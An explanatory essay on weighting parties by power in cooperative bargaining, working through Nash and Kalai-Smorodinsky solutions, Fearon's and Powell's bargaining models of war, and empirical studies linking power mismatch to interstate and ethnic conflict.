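# Weighting Parties by Power in Cooperative Bargaining: Deterring War, Measuring Power and the Incentive to Arm

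## What is cooperative bargaining, and what does a weight do in it?

Cooperative bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who could all gain from a joint plan but disagree about which one to adopt, such as an employer and a trade union, or two states that trade with each other. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the subject its mathematical form. Most later work keeps Nash's set-up, which specifies the plans open to the parties, how much each plan is worth to each of them, and what happens if they fail to agree. A bargaining rule uses this information to select one plan. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a rule can be read either as a prediction of the outcome rational bargainers will reach or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator might make.

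Some bargaining rules treat all parties alike, while others give each party a weight, a number that sets how much its utility counts in choosing the joint plan. One proposal bases these weights on power, meaning what a party could secure for itself, or do to others, without an agreement. The case for this is mostly practical, because a party that expects more from a fight than from the plan has a reason to refuse the plan, or to sign it and break it later. The objections are that power is hard to measure and that rewarding it may encourage parties to build more of it.

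### Utility and the disagreement point

Suppose two parties, A and B, have 10 units of a good to divide. If talks fail, each gets a fallback of 1 unit and the rest is wasted. Each party cares only about how many units it gets, and values every unit equally. If A's fallback rises to 6 units and nothing else changes, an offer of 5 units, which was much better for A than no deal, is now worse.

Real bargains rarely concern one divisible good, so the theory works with utilities instead of units. A utility function gives each outcome a number based on a person's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana gets the number 1 and a coconut 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability *s* at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for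 certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. The choice of bananas and coconuts as the ends of the scale is arbitrary, and other endpoints would give different numbers with the same order and relative spacing. If *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au + b* for any positive *a*. Utility therefore has no natural zero, since *b* can be any number, and no natural unit, since *a* can be any positive number.

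This makes it risky to compare one person's gains with another's. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small objects, and under Nash's solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his. We can't conclude that Bill got the better deal, because multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten would describe his preferences equally well.

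The feasible set contains the pairs of utilities that the available plans would give A and B, plotted with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other. Its outer edge is the Pareto frontier, the outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing. In the 10-unit case, the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree, which is (1, 1) at first and later (6, 1). Kıbrıs stresses that this point differs in kind from every other point on the graph. Either party can bring about disagreement alone, while an agreed plan needs everyone's consent.

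The disagreement point also solves one of the two problems with utility scales. If one measures each party's utility as a gain over its disagreement payoff, the zero is no longer arbitrary, although the unit still is.

### Three rules

Write *a* and *b* for the utilities that a plan gives A and B, and *a₀* and *b₀* for their disagreement payoffs. The symmetric Nash solution is the plan with the largest product of gains:

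(a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

With fallbacks of 1 and 1, this gives each party 5 units. With fallbacks of 6 for A and 1 for B, the parties would get a total of 7 units without a deal, so the deal adds 3. The product is largest when each takes half of the 3, so A gets 7.5 units and B gets 2.5.

Nash started from conditions that a solution ought to meet and showed that only the product meets them all. Kıbrıs's version has four conditions. Pareto optimality requires that no other plan be better for one party without being worse for the other. Symmetry requires equal payoffs when the problem looks the same from both sides, and Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance requires that changing the units of a party's utilities not change the chosen plan. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that parties who would choose a plan from a large set also choose it from any subset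 that contains it.

The proof starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and rescaling the two utilities so that the plan with the largest product is at (1, 1), as scale invariance allows. No feasible plan can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because if one did, a gamble with a small chance of that plan and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line a + b = 2. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1), and by independence (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that efficiency and symmetry alone give an even split when players with the same utility function divide a pie.

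Independence is the condition that critics have liked least. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different list of four axioms singles out a different solution. They replaced independence with a monotonicity condition: if new options appear and the other party's best hope stays where it was, a party must not lose by them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the frontier where

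(a − a₀) / (aₘ − a₀) = (b − b₀) / (bₘ − b₀)

Here *aₘ* is the most A could get from any plan that leaves B at or above its fallback, and *bₘ* is defined the same way for B. Each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

The two solutions coincide on a straight frontier, as in the 10-unit case, but they differ in an example from Kıbrıs. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1, and both get zero if talks fail. The Union's utility is 1 − *t*, and the candidate's is the square root of *t*, which makes it averse to risk. The Nash solution is a tariff of one third, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about 0.38. If both sides were indifferent to risk, either rule would give one half. So under both rules a party gets less if it is more afraid of a breakdown, even though both rules are symmetric.

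The weighted sum of utilities is a rule of another kind. It selects the plan that maximises

w × a + v × b

where *w* and *v* are the weights. The main argument for it is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi: if the parties and a judge of the joint plan all rank gambles by expected utility, and the judge sides with the parties wherever they agree, then the judge's ranking is a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, as Harsanyi himself noted in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

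The sum does not include disagreement payoffs, so the plan with the highest total can leave a party below its fallback. The result also depends on the units used for each party's utility. In the tariff example, maximizing the equally weighted sum of the two utilities gives a tariff of one quarter. Doubling the Union's utility numbers lowers that tariff to one sixteenth, even though the Union's preferences are the same. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs do not change.

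### What changing a weight does

In the 10-unit case with utility equal to units, the parties' utilities add up to 10 however they divide the good, so an equally weighted sum ranks every division the same. If A has a weight of 0.51 and B has 0.49, the best plan gives A everything. The weights in a sum act as an exchange rate that sets how much of B's utility may be given up for a unit of A's. When the trade-off between the two utilities is constant, as it is here, a slight change in that rate can shift the whole good to one party.

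With a curved frontier, the shift is gradual. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of its units, so each extra unit adds less utility than the last. Equal weights then give each party 5 units. Tripling A's weight gives A 9 units and B 1. To get the 6 units of its higher fallback, A needs a weight about 1.22 times B's.

That last figure is an example of a general result. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between agents with different values, observes that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum. Every efficient bargain therefore has a set of weights that would reproduce it. This is of limited help in choosing weights, because to find the weights that keep A content, one must first know which bargain does.

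The Nash product takes weights as exponents:

(a − a₀)ᵖ × (b − b₀)¹⁻ᵖ

This is the weighted Nash solution, which meets all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. Let *p* be three quarters and utility equal units again. With fallbacks of 1 and 1, the deal adds 8 units. A takes three quarters of them and ends with 7 units, leaving B with 3. With fallbacks of 6 and 1, the deal adds only 3 units, and A ends with 8.25 and B with 1.75. The weight here sets each party's share of the gains from agreement, so B never gets less than its fallback of 1 unit, however unequal the weights.

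Units also don't affect which plan maximizes the product. Multiplying A's utilities by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every plan, so the same plan wins. In a sum, changing a party's units has the same effect as changing its weight, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can choose the parties' scales so that the weights vanish from the formula. Calling two parties equally weighted in a sum therefore means nothing until somebody has fixed a common scale.

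### Three meanings of "equal weighting"

Much of the dispute over equal weighting comes from treating an equal split of the prize, equal weights on utilities, and an equal claim on the gains from agreement as the same thing.

An equal split gives A and B 5 units each, whatever their fallbacks are. We can calculate it without knowing their utilities, as long as the prize can be measured and halved. But if A's fallback is 6, A does better by walking away.

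Weighting utilities equally requires a common scale. Proposals include running every party's utility from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best, and giving all utilities the same variance. No such scale by itself guarantees a party at least its fallback. In an example from Treutlein, two players would each get 0 if both pursued their own interest. Scaling their utilities to equal variance and adding them selects a plan that gives one player 3 and the other −1. Treutlein concludes that a player who makes a sacrifice and receives nothing for it would decline to take part.

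The symmetric Nash solution gives the parties an equal claim on the gains, as does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in a different form. A gets 7.5 units and B gets 2.5, but each gets 1.5 of the 3 units that the deal adds. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, attributes the contrast with a utilitarian sum to what the utilities mean. In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions they only record preferences, while in a utilitarian sum they measure amounts of something real, such as willingness to pay.

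| Arrangement | A's units, fallbacks 1 and 1 | A's units, fallbacks 6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 |
| Equal weights in a sum (utility is the square root of units) | 5 | 5 |
| Symmetric Nash solution (utility equals units) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Nash product with A's weight at three quarters (utility equals units) | 7 | 8.25 |

The complaint that equal weighting gives the strong too little therefore holds against an equal split, and often against equal weights in a sum. It is much weaker against an equal claim on the gains, because A's fallback already reflects its strength. Giving A a larger exponent for the same strength would count that strength twice. A larger exponent needs another justification, such as an advantage that the disagreement point leaves out.

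Even when parties have equal claims, the outcome can depend on who counts as a party. Treutlein considers three players who divide one unit of utility between two goals, one shared by two of the players and the other held by the third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the shared goal half of the unit, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds, so a goal with more adherents does better under the Nash solution. A faction might therefore gain by presenting itself as two parties under the Nash solution, but not under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

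### Agreements that bind

Bargaining is usually called cooperative if an agreement binds the parties once they have made it, whether or not they are friendly. In Treutlein's model, which is typical, the players can negotiate a binding agreement, and if anyone refuses, all of them carry out their disagreement actions. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, would leave enforcement out of the definition, arguing that the theory identifies payoffs and does not cover how anyone imposes them. Agreements still need enforcement, and Serrano quotes a 1953 paper in which Nash granted that the parties require "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments".

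A court can enforce an agreement between an employer and a union, but parties strong enough to fight each other may have no one to enforce theirs. Each must then consider that the other may defect, by refusing or breaking the agreement in order to take more by force. The model accounts for refusal, since the disagreement point describes what follows from it, but not for breach. Suppose that A and B settle on 7.5 and 2.5 units, to be delivered over some years, and that the early deliveries strengthen A until it could secure 8 by itself. An enforcer would hold A to the original terms. Without one, the agreement has to remain better for each party than its fallback for as long as it runs, and a division that was acceptable at signing may not.

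Nash's 1950 paper also covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent, which excludes war. Parties that can harm each other may improve their bargain by choosing what they would do if talks broke down, and the disagreement point then becomes a threat point.

With three or more parties, a group can leave an agreement together. The core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by leaving. Serrano stresses that the core is a test of stability, not fairness, and Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can lie outside it.

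## Why can equal weighting make war pay for a powerful party?

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful settlement ought to leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows when such settlements exist. Its model calculates the least that each side will accept, which shows when an equal split would give one side less than that.

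### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory. A settlement gives A a share *x* and leaves B the rest. If they fight instead, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting costs A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*, whoever wins. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so the same casualties are a larger cost in a war over something minor.

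If each state simply wants as large a share as possible and has no particular liking for or fear of risk, A's war payoff is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c

and B's is 1 − p − d. A prefers every settlement that gives it more than p − c. B prefers every settlement that leaves it more than 1 − p − d, which means that A's share must be below p + d. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

p − c < x < p + d

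This is the bargaining range. Its width is c + d, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal whenever that cost is positive.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.8, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. A therefore expects 0.7 from war and B expects 0.1, so both prefer peace only if A's share is between 0.7 and 0.9. An equal split gives A 0.5, so A expects to gain 0.2 by fighting.

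This is bad for B too. The equal split would give B 0.5, but if A fights, B can expect only 0.1. A settlement that favoured A could have left B with up to 0.3.

A's gain from fighting is not enough to explain a war, and Fearon criticises earlier scholars for stopping there. If war is worth 0.7 to A, B can offer 0.75 and both will be better off than if they fought. Parties who are free to drop the equal split should therefore settle on a division that both prefer to war. War becomes likely when they are bound to the equal split, for example by a treaty that neither can amend or an arbitrator who will propose nothing else, because this can rule out every bargain that would have kept the peace.

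The equal split is safe as long as A's advantage is small compared with its costs. A will accept half if p − c is no more than 0.5. In the example, A's costs would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.3. With costs of 0.1 on each side, the results for other odds are:

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both prefer to war | A's gain from war over an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.1 |
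| 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 |

War can end trade as well as cause casualties and damage. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, model two countries that each turn their share of a resource into a different good and then trade, unless they go to war. If the two goods are different enough, even a country certain to win does better with half of the resource and a trading partner than with all of it and no partner.

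When war pays for A, A is what *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) calls dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather impose a settlement by force than take what it would get from bargaining without force. At most one side can be dissatisfied, because the two war payoffs add up to less than the whole prize. The other side then gets more than it could win by fighting, so it has something to give up.

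### Symmetric rules that keep the peace

The symmetric Nash solution treats A and B alike, yet it avoids the problem if the disagreement point is war. It selects the share that maximises

(x − 0.7) × (1 − x − 0.1)

The two gains add up to 0.2 whatever *x* is, so their product is largest when they are equal. A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2, each 0.1 more than it would have after a war.

In general, A's share under this rule is p + (d − c)/2, as long as that is no more than the whole prize. Here it equals A's chance of winning only because the two sides' costs are the same. If B's costs were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would get 0.85. So a party gets a larger share if it has less to lose in a war, as well as if it is more likely to win.

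Other symmetric rules give the same result. Under equal sacrifice, which Garfinkel and Syropoulos consider, each party falls equally far short of the most it could get while the other still preferred a deal to war. In the example, those maximums are 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so a division of 0.8 and 0.2 leaves each party 0.1 short. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives 0.8 and 0.2, because the frontier is a straight line.

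The equal split therefore fails because it ignores what each party could get by fighting, not because it treats the parties equally. The Nash solution would fail in the same way with the wrong disagreement point. If an arbitrator assumed that a breakdown would leave both parties with nothing, the symmetric Nash solution would give each of them half, and A would again do better by fighting.

A simpler rule, which needs no estimate of the costs of war, is to give each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, that both sides prefer this division to war. Each gets for certain what war would have given it on average, and avoids the cost of fighting. This holds for any positive costs, provided that neither side likes risk.

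Any other division inside the bargaining range would also keep the peace, but the parties may care a great deal about where in the range they end up. If A can make a final offer that B must take or leave, A can claim almost 0.9. If B makes the final offer, it can hold A to little more than 0.7.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on compromise between groups with different values, contrasts the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say with bargains it describes as "necessarily weighted by power". The outcome here fits that description, since A gets four times as much as B. But power affects the outcome only through the war payoffs, because the Nash product used here gives both parties the same exponent.

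### The slug and the republic

The parties often want different things, so there is no single prize to halve. A natural way to treat them equally is to rescale each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximise the sum. In *Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2013) uses a story to show how this can go wrong.

In Armstrong's example, the New Republic, which governs a galaxy and commands its battle fleets and the industry of countless planetary systems, meets a slug that lives on a plant and may own one leaf. If they rescale their utilities without regard to what each controls, the slug's preferences count for as much as the republic's, and a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to the slug. Armstrong argues that the powerful party would not accept this.

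Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each party cares only about its share of the galaxy's output and that its utility is the square root of that share, so both utility scales already run from 0 to 1. Equal weights then give the slug half the output. Without a deal, the republic would keep almost all of it, and the slug could not stop it.

How much the republic loses depends on how many resources it takes to satisfy the slug. If one extra leaf were enough to satisfy the slug completely, the same rule would take only a leaf from the republic. The republic would still be worse off than with no deal, but the loss would be too small to fight over. Equal weights on rescaled utilities become a serious problem when the weak party has little to offer and its wishes take a lot of resources to satisfy.

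Armstrong's second complaint is that the republic's preferences already merge those of countless individuals, so it makes no sense to count it as one party against one slug. This complaint is about how many individuals each party represents, so it would apply even if the slug had a fleet of its own. The first complaint was about what the republic could get by refusing, and Armstrong's remedy addresses that one by rescaling each party's utility according to how much it would value controlling the other.

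### When two parties can leave a third

With more than two parties, a rule can fail even if it gives everyone more than they would get if all cooperation collapsed, because some of them would do better in a smaller group. Treutlein gives an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units of utility for themselves alone, 2.5 units for each of players 1 and 2, or 2 units for each of the three players. Player 3 is less useful to the others, since it can produce only 3 units for itself or half a unit for each of players 1 and 2.

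If nobody cooperates, each player gets 3. With that as the disagreement point, the symmetric Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. All three gain, but players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Symmetric Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
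| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The Nash solution favours player 3 because the others lose little by helping it. When player 1 switches from helping only the pair to helping everyone, players 1 and 2 lose half a unit each and player 3 gains 2 units. Player 3, by contrast, must give up 3 units to produce half a unit for each of the others. The product of gains is largest when players 1 and 2 spend two thirds of their effort on the option that helps everyone and one third on the option that helps only the pair, while player 3 works entirely for itself. Player 3 thus contributes nothing and gains the most. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same defect, as Treutlein notes.

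Players 1 and 2 can leave player 3 out just by no longer working on its behalf, without attacking it. The disagreement point doesn't reflect this option because it represents a complete collapse of cooperation, in which players 1 and 2 also stop helping each other. As in the case of A and B, the rule is symmetric but leaves out an alternative that some of the parties have.

The payoffs (5, 5, 3) are in the core. Players 1 and 2 can produce at most 10 units for themselves without player 3, so they cannot both get more than 5 by leaving. Player 3 can get 3 on its own. No deal among all three gives everyone more, because players 1 and 2 would lose more by helping player 3 than it could give back and still have more than 3. This is the only outcome in the core that treats players 1 and 2 alike, and it gives player 3 only what it could get alone.

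Treutlein observes that if the disagreement point is in the core, the Nash solution is too. But such a point may not exist. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 gain by cooperating, but player 3 benefits from what they do separately. If each player outside a group pursues its own goals, no feasible payoffs satisfy both the pair and player 3.

### What the argument assumes

The bargaining range depends on the odds of victory, which both sides know in the example. If B thought its chance of winning was 0.5 instead of 0.2, it would demand at least 0.4 while A demanded at least 0.7, and no division would satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders should still realise that there is only one true probability, so a mutually acceptable bargain must exist. They may still fail to find it, especially since each side may have private information about its strength and reasons to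 exaggerate it.

The argument also holds only if the parties can divide the prize or compensate each other. Fearon thinks they usually can, because states can link issues or pay each other, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. But some prizes are hard to divide. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and probably no one considered having the candidates take turns.

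In principle, a lottery could replace the war. A would get the throne with probability 0.8, and both sides would avoid the cost of fighting. But the loser of the lottery would get nothing, while even B could expect 0.1 from a war, so the loser would have a reason to fight. The parties cannot commit to accepting the result, and Powell (2006) argues for this kind of reason that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war.

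Attitudes to risk can change whether a powerful party prefers war to an equal split. Suppose the odds and costs stay the same, with the costs now measured in utility, and each side's utility is the square root of its share, so that both dislike risk. A's war payoff is still 0.7, but a certain share of 0.49 now gives it the same utility, so it would narrowly accept an equal split. If utility is instead the square of the share, so that both sides like risk, A wants at least 0.84 and B at least 0.32, which together exceed the whole prize. The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* show that mild risk-seeking need not eliminate the bargaining range, but strong risk-seeking on both sides can. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been so fond of gambling, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

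So far A and B have each acted as a single agent that cares only about its share and the costs of fighting. A leader who gains from victory while others bear the costs would want at least 0.8 for A, since he or she would ignore the 0.1 that fighting costs the country. Baliga and Sjöström note that pride, ideology or attachment to a sacred site can make compromise impossible. But if A valued equality enough for its own sake, it might accept half even though war would bring it more territory.

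Finally, A must be able to fight and keep what it wins. If a court or a stronger third party would prevent either, 0.7 no longer describes what A gets without an agreement. The agents in Treutlein's model live in causally disconnected parts of the universe, so none of them can attack another or seize what it holds, although each still cares about what the others do. Where fighting is possible, an advantage to striking first can narrow the range of divisions that neither side would fight to overturn. Suppose that striking first raises either side's chance of victory by 0.1. A then expects 0.8 from a surprise attack and B expects 0.2, so the only division in the range is 0.8 and 0.2. With a larger first-strike advantage, no division would be safe without an enforcer. Even without such an advantage, a division can fall outside the range if the balance of power shifts.

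## Does conflict follow when shares and power diverge?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed over whether war is less likely when two rivals are equally strong or when one dominates. Dominance makes the weaker state more likely to give in to any particular demand, but it also leads the stronger state to demand more, so the two effects push the risk of war in opposite directions. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models both effects and finds that neither view holds in general. In the model, the risk of war depends on the power mismatch, the gap between a state's share of the benefits and its share of fighting strength.

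### Powell's model

States A and B are bargaining over territory. A holds a share *q* of it and would win a war with probability *p*, which both sides know. They take turns proposing a new division, and the side that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or attack. The existing division stays in place until they agree or fight.

If each side also knew what a war would cost the other, B would always offer A just enough to prevent one. War becomes possible when B is unsure of A's costs. A larger offer is more likely to satisfy A, but it gives away territory that B might have kept. B therefore often accepts some risk of war in the hope of giving up less.

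Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war but holds only half of the territory, and B thinks A's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the territory's full value. If war would cost B half of that value, B's best offer is a share of 0.55. A attacks if its cost is below 0.25, so the risk of war is 25 percent. If war would cost B nothing, B offers only the half that A already holds, and the risk is 30 percent. If war would cost B the full value, B offers 0.8 and there is no risk of war.

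Averaged over B's possible costs, which Powell assumes follow the same distribution as A's, the probability of war is

|p − q| − |p − q|²

for gaps of up to one half. For larger gaps it stays at one quarter, a ceiling that comes from the assumed range of costs.

| A's chance of winning | Risk of war if A holds 0.5 | Risk of war if A holds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0 |

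An even division is safe between equal states but dangerous between unequal ones, and a division that suits unequal states is dangerous between equals. When shares match power (*p* = *q*), neither side can credibly threaten war, so nobody needs to guess how large a concession would prevent it.

The risk of war is lowest when the division mirrors power, for any beliefs about costs, provided that neither state likes risk. The claim that a larger gap between the division and power means a higher risk of war is less secure. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, Powell gives a counterexample with risk-averse parties in a lopsided bargaining problem.

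That paper also covers agreements that create new benefits, where the relevant gap is between *p* and the share A would get under the Nash solution if nobody could use force. Powell applies the model to lawsuits as well. A plaintiff who could not go to court would get nothing, so the stronger the case, the wider the gap and the more likely a trial.

Powell's result also depends on the existing division staying in place during the talks. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state seizes territory, and the other must then accept the new division or fight. Powell reports that the risk of war in that model does not depend on the distribution of power.

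*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) models wars that can end without a decisive victory. The side that does better gains more control over the institutions that divide the benefits afterwards. A militarily stronger party may therefore fight even if its present share matches its strength, because it expects the war to increase that share. This incentive is stronger when wars are less decisive.

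### Evidence from pairs of states

Early statistical studies disagreed about whether war is less likely between equally powerful states. Some found that it is, others found that it is more likely, and one found it less likely in the nineteenth century and more likely in the twentieth. Powell suggests that the studies disagreed partly because they did not control for the existing division of benefits. If states with unequal power mostly have unequal shares in one sample and equal shares in another, the same imbalance of power will go with peace in the first and war in the second. But Powell had no good way to measure the division, and noted that using one available measure amounted to assuming that risk-neutral states always split the benefits evenly.

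Herrera and colleagues tested the mismatch theory on 325 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2011. They measured a country's military power by its share of the pair's combined troops and its benefits by its share of their combined GDP. The mismatch is the gap between these two shares. Depending on the control variables, the odds of a new conflict were 8 to 12 times as high at a mismatch of 1 as at a mismatch of 0. But a mismatch of 1 would require one country to have all the troops and the other all the output. At a mismatch of 0.1, which is a more useful comparison, the odds were about a quarter higher than at 0.

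The conflicts in this test come from a dataset of militarised disputes, a much wider category than war. The estimates without control variables imply that a pair with no mismatch has about a 5 percent chance of a new conflict each year, and a pair with a mismatch of 0.1 has about a 6 percent chance. Herrera and colleagues present the results as correlations and leave causation to later work.

GDP is a doubtful measure of what a country gets from an existing settlement. Most of a country's output is not in dispute with its neighbour, and some of it pays for weapons, so GDP also partly measures power. The causation may also run the other way, because a country that expects to fight may raise a large army for the size of its economy. The estimate barely changes after controlling for the number of each country's long-standing rivals and other features of the pair, but that count can miss a new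 threat.

### Evidence from ethnic groups

Within a country, researchers can measure a group's share of the benefits by its share of political office. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) used a dataset of every politically relevant ethnic group's access to central state power from 1946 to 2005. They found that rebellion was more likely among groups excluded from government, especially those that had recently lost power.

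A very small group with no ministers may already have about as large a share of government as it could win by force, so exclusion alone doesn't show that a group's share falls short of its power. Comparing excluded groups of different strengths is a closer test. In *Ethno-Nationalist Dyads and Civil War*, Cederman, Buhaug and Rød paired governments with excluded groups from 1951 to 2005 and found that the risk of conflict rose with a group's size relative to the group in power.

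Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, measured the political and military power of ethnic groups in 44 countries in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012. They measured political power by comparing each group's rank with the government's, using expert rankings that run from "discriminated" to "monopolist". They measured military power by training a machine-learning model to predict each group's chance of defeating the government. They classed a group as mismatched if its political power was in the lower half and its military power in the top quarter, or if its political power was in the upper half and its military power in the bottom quarter.

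In an average year, about 11 percent of groups without a mismatch were in conflict with the government. Mismatched groups were about 5 percentage points more likely to be in conflict than other groups in the same country and year. When the researchers also compared each group with itself over time, the difference was 4.4 points. They counted a group as in conflict if even one event that year killed someone, which is why the 11 percent figure is so high.

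The rankings are ordinal, so the steps from "powerless" to "junior partner" and from "junior partner" to "senior partner" may not represent equal gains in power. For 14 African countries, Morelli and colleagues therefore used cabinet seats, dividing a group's seats by those of the governing group. An increase of 0.16 in the mismatch, one standard deviation, was associated with a rise of about 3 percentage points in the risk of conflict, from an average of 8 percent. Cabinet seats are also an imperfect measure, because a minister may control little money and a group can benefit from a government in which it has no ministers.

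The association appeared only among groups with a mismatch above the median. This fits the theory, in which a small gap is not worth a war. Within the same group over time, the risk rose by about 8 points when military power was high and political power low, but did not rise detectably in the opposite case. Powell's formula treats the two cases alike. Morelli and colleagues suggest that a militarily strong group with little political power has the more direct reason to attack, while a government that attacks a weak but well-represented group may be acting on fears about the future.

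The researchers often had to link rebel organisations to ethnic groups by where the fighting took place. This method found the right group in about three quarters of the cases they could check. When they used only links from an existing dataset, the estimated difference fell to between 3 and 4 points. The number of conflicts also fell, so the proportional increase in risk was no smaller.

### Which sort of power, and which sort of war

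These results bear on power sharing, which often aims to give each group office in proportion to its population. Morelli and colleagues point out that a group with 30 percent of the voters may have a much higher or lower chance of winning a war, so proportional representation can leave its share of office out of line with its military power. They cite the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 in Northern Ireland as a success because it changed both the groups' military power, through disarmament, and their shares, through access to office and public-sector jobs.

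Their other example, Angola, is less encouraging. The rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991 but returned to war after losing a winner-take-all election in 1992. It signed a power-sharing agreement in 1994, but that also failed, and full-scale war resumed in 1998.

A group's share may match its power in one kind of war but not in another. Morelli and Rohner (2010) distinguish wars for control of the central government from wars of secession. In their model, dividing natural-resource income in proportion to fighting strength helps prevent a war over the central government, while preventing secession requires a division that reflects where the resources are. A minority that could never capture the capital might still be able to hold an oil-rich province, so its chance of winning a war over the central government would understate what it could secure without an agreement.

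Bringing more groups into government also carries a risk. In *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict*, a study of independent states since 1945, Wimmer, Cederman and Min found that excluding large parts of the population from government made rebellion more likely. But they found more violent infighting where many competing elites shared power.

### How much the data can establish about causes

Morelli and colleagues do not interpret their estimates as causal, although they argue that the main alternative explanations matter little in their data. One is that a group arms because it already plans to rebel. Their measure of military power reduces this problem because it mostly reflects lasting features of a group, such as its territory, rather than its current weapons. Another is that fighting makes a group stronger, so that conflict produces the mismatch. This is harder to rule out because past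 wars and outside support are among the inputs to the measure. A government that expects a revolt might also dismiss a group's ministers, which would create a mismatch just before the fighting began.

Powell argued in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war because the rising side cannot commit to not using its new strength later. Such a shift also tends to open a gap between power and the existing division. Researchers who find that war follows a gap may therefore be detecting the effect of the declining side's fear of the future, even if the rising side would have accepted a peaceful adjustment.

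War is also rare, which limits what the comparisons can show. Even when a single death counts as conflict, roughly five out of six mismatched groups were not in conflict in a given year. Comparisons of the same group over time depend on the minority of groups whose mismatch and conflict status both changed. Successful concessions are hard to identify in the data because nobody can observe the war that would have happened without them.

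### Leaders who gain from war

Jackson and Morelli (2006), in *Political Bias and War*, offer a rival explanation, in which a war can start even when shares match power, because the leader who decides on it gains more than the country does. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. A bias of 1 means the leader faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country. The bias could be higher for a general who gains power through conquest, or lower for a politician who would lose office after a defeat.

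Suppose two countries have equal wealth and equal chances of winning a war. War destroys 10 percent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. For every 100 units of wealth, each country expects to gain 20 from victory, lose 20 from defeat and lose 10 to the fighting, so war leaves it 10 worse off on average. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the expected gain double, as 40, and expects to come out 10 ahead. In this example, any bias above 1.5 makes war attractive to a leader, even though each country's share of the wealth equals its chance of winning.

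If neither leader is biased and the countries can enforce a treaty, some transfer between them will always prevent war. If a leader is biased enough, there may be no such transfer. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this could explain why democracies rarely fight each other, provided that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. They add that a country may benefit from choosing a somewhat biased leader, because rivals will pay more to keep the peace.

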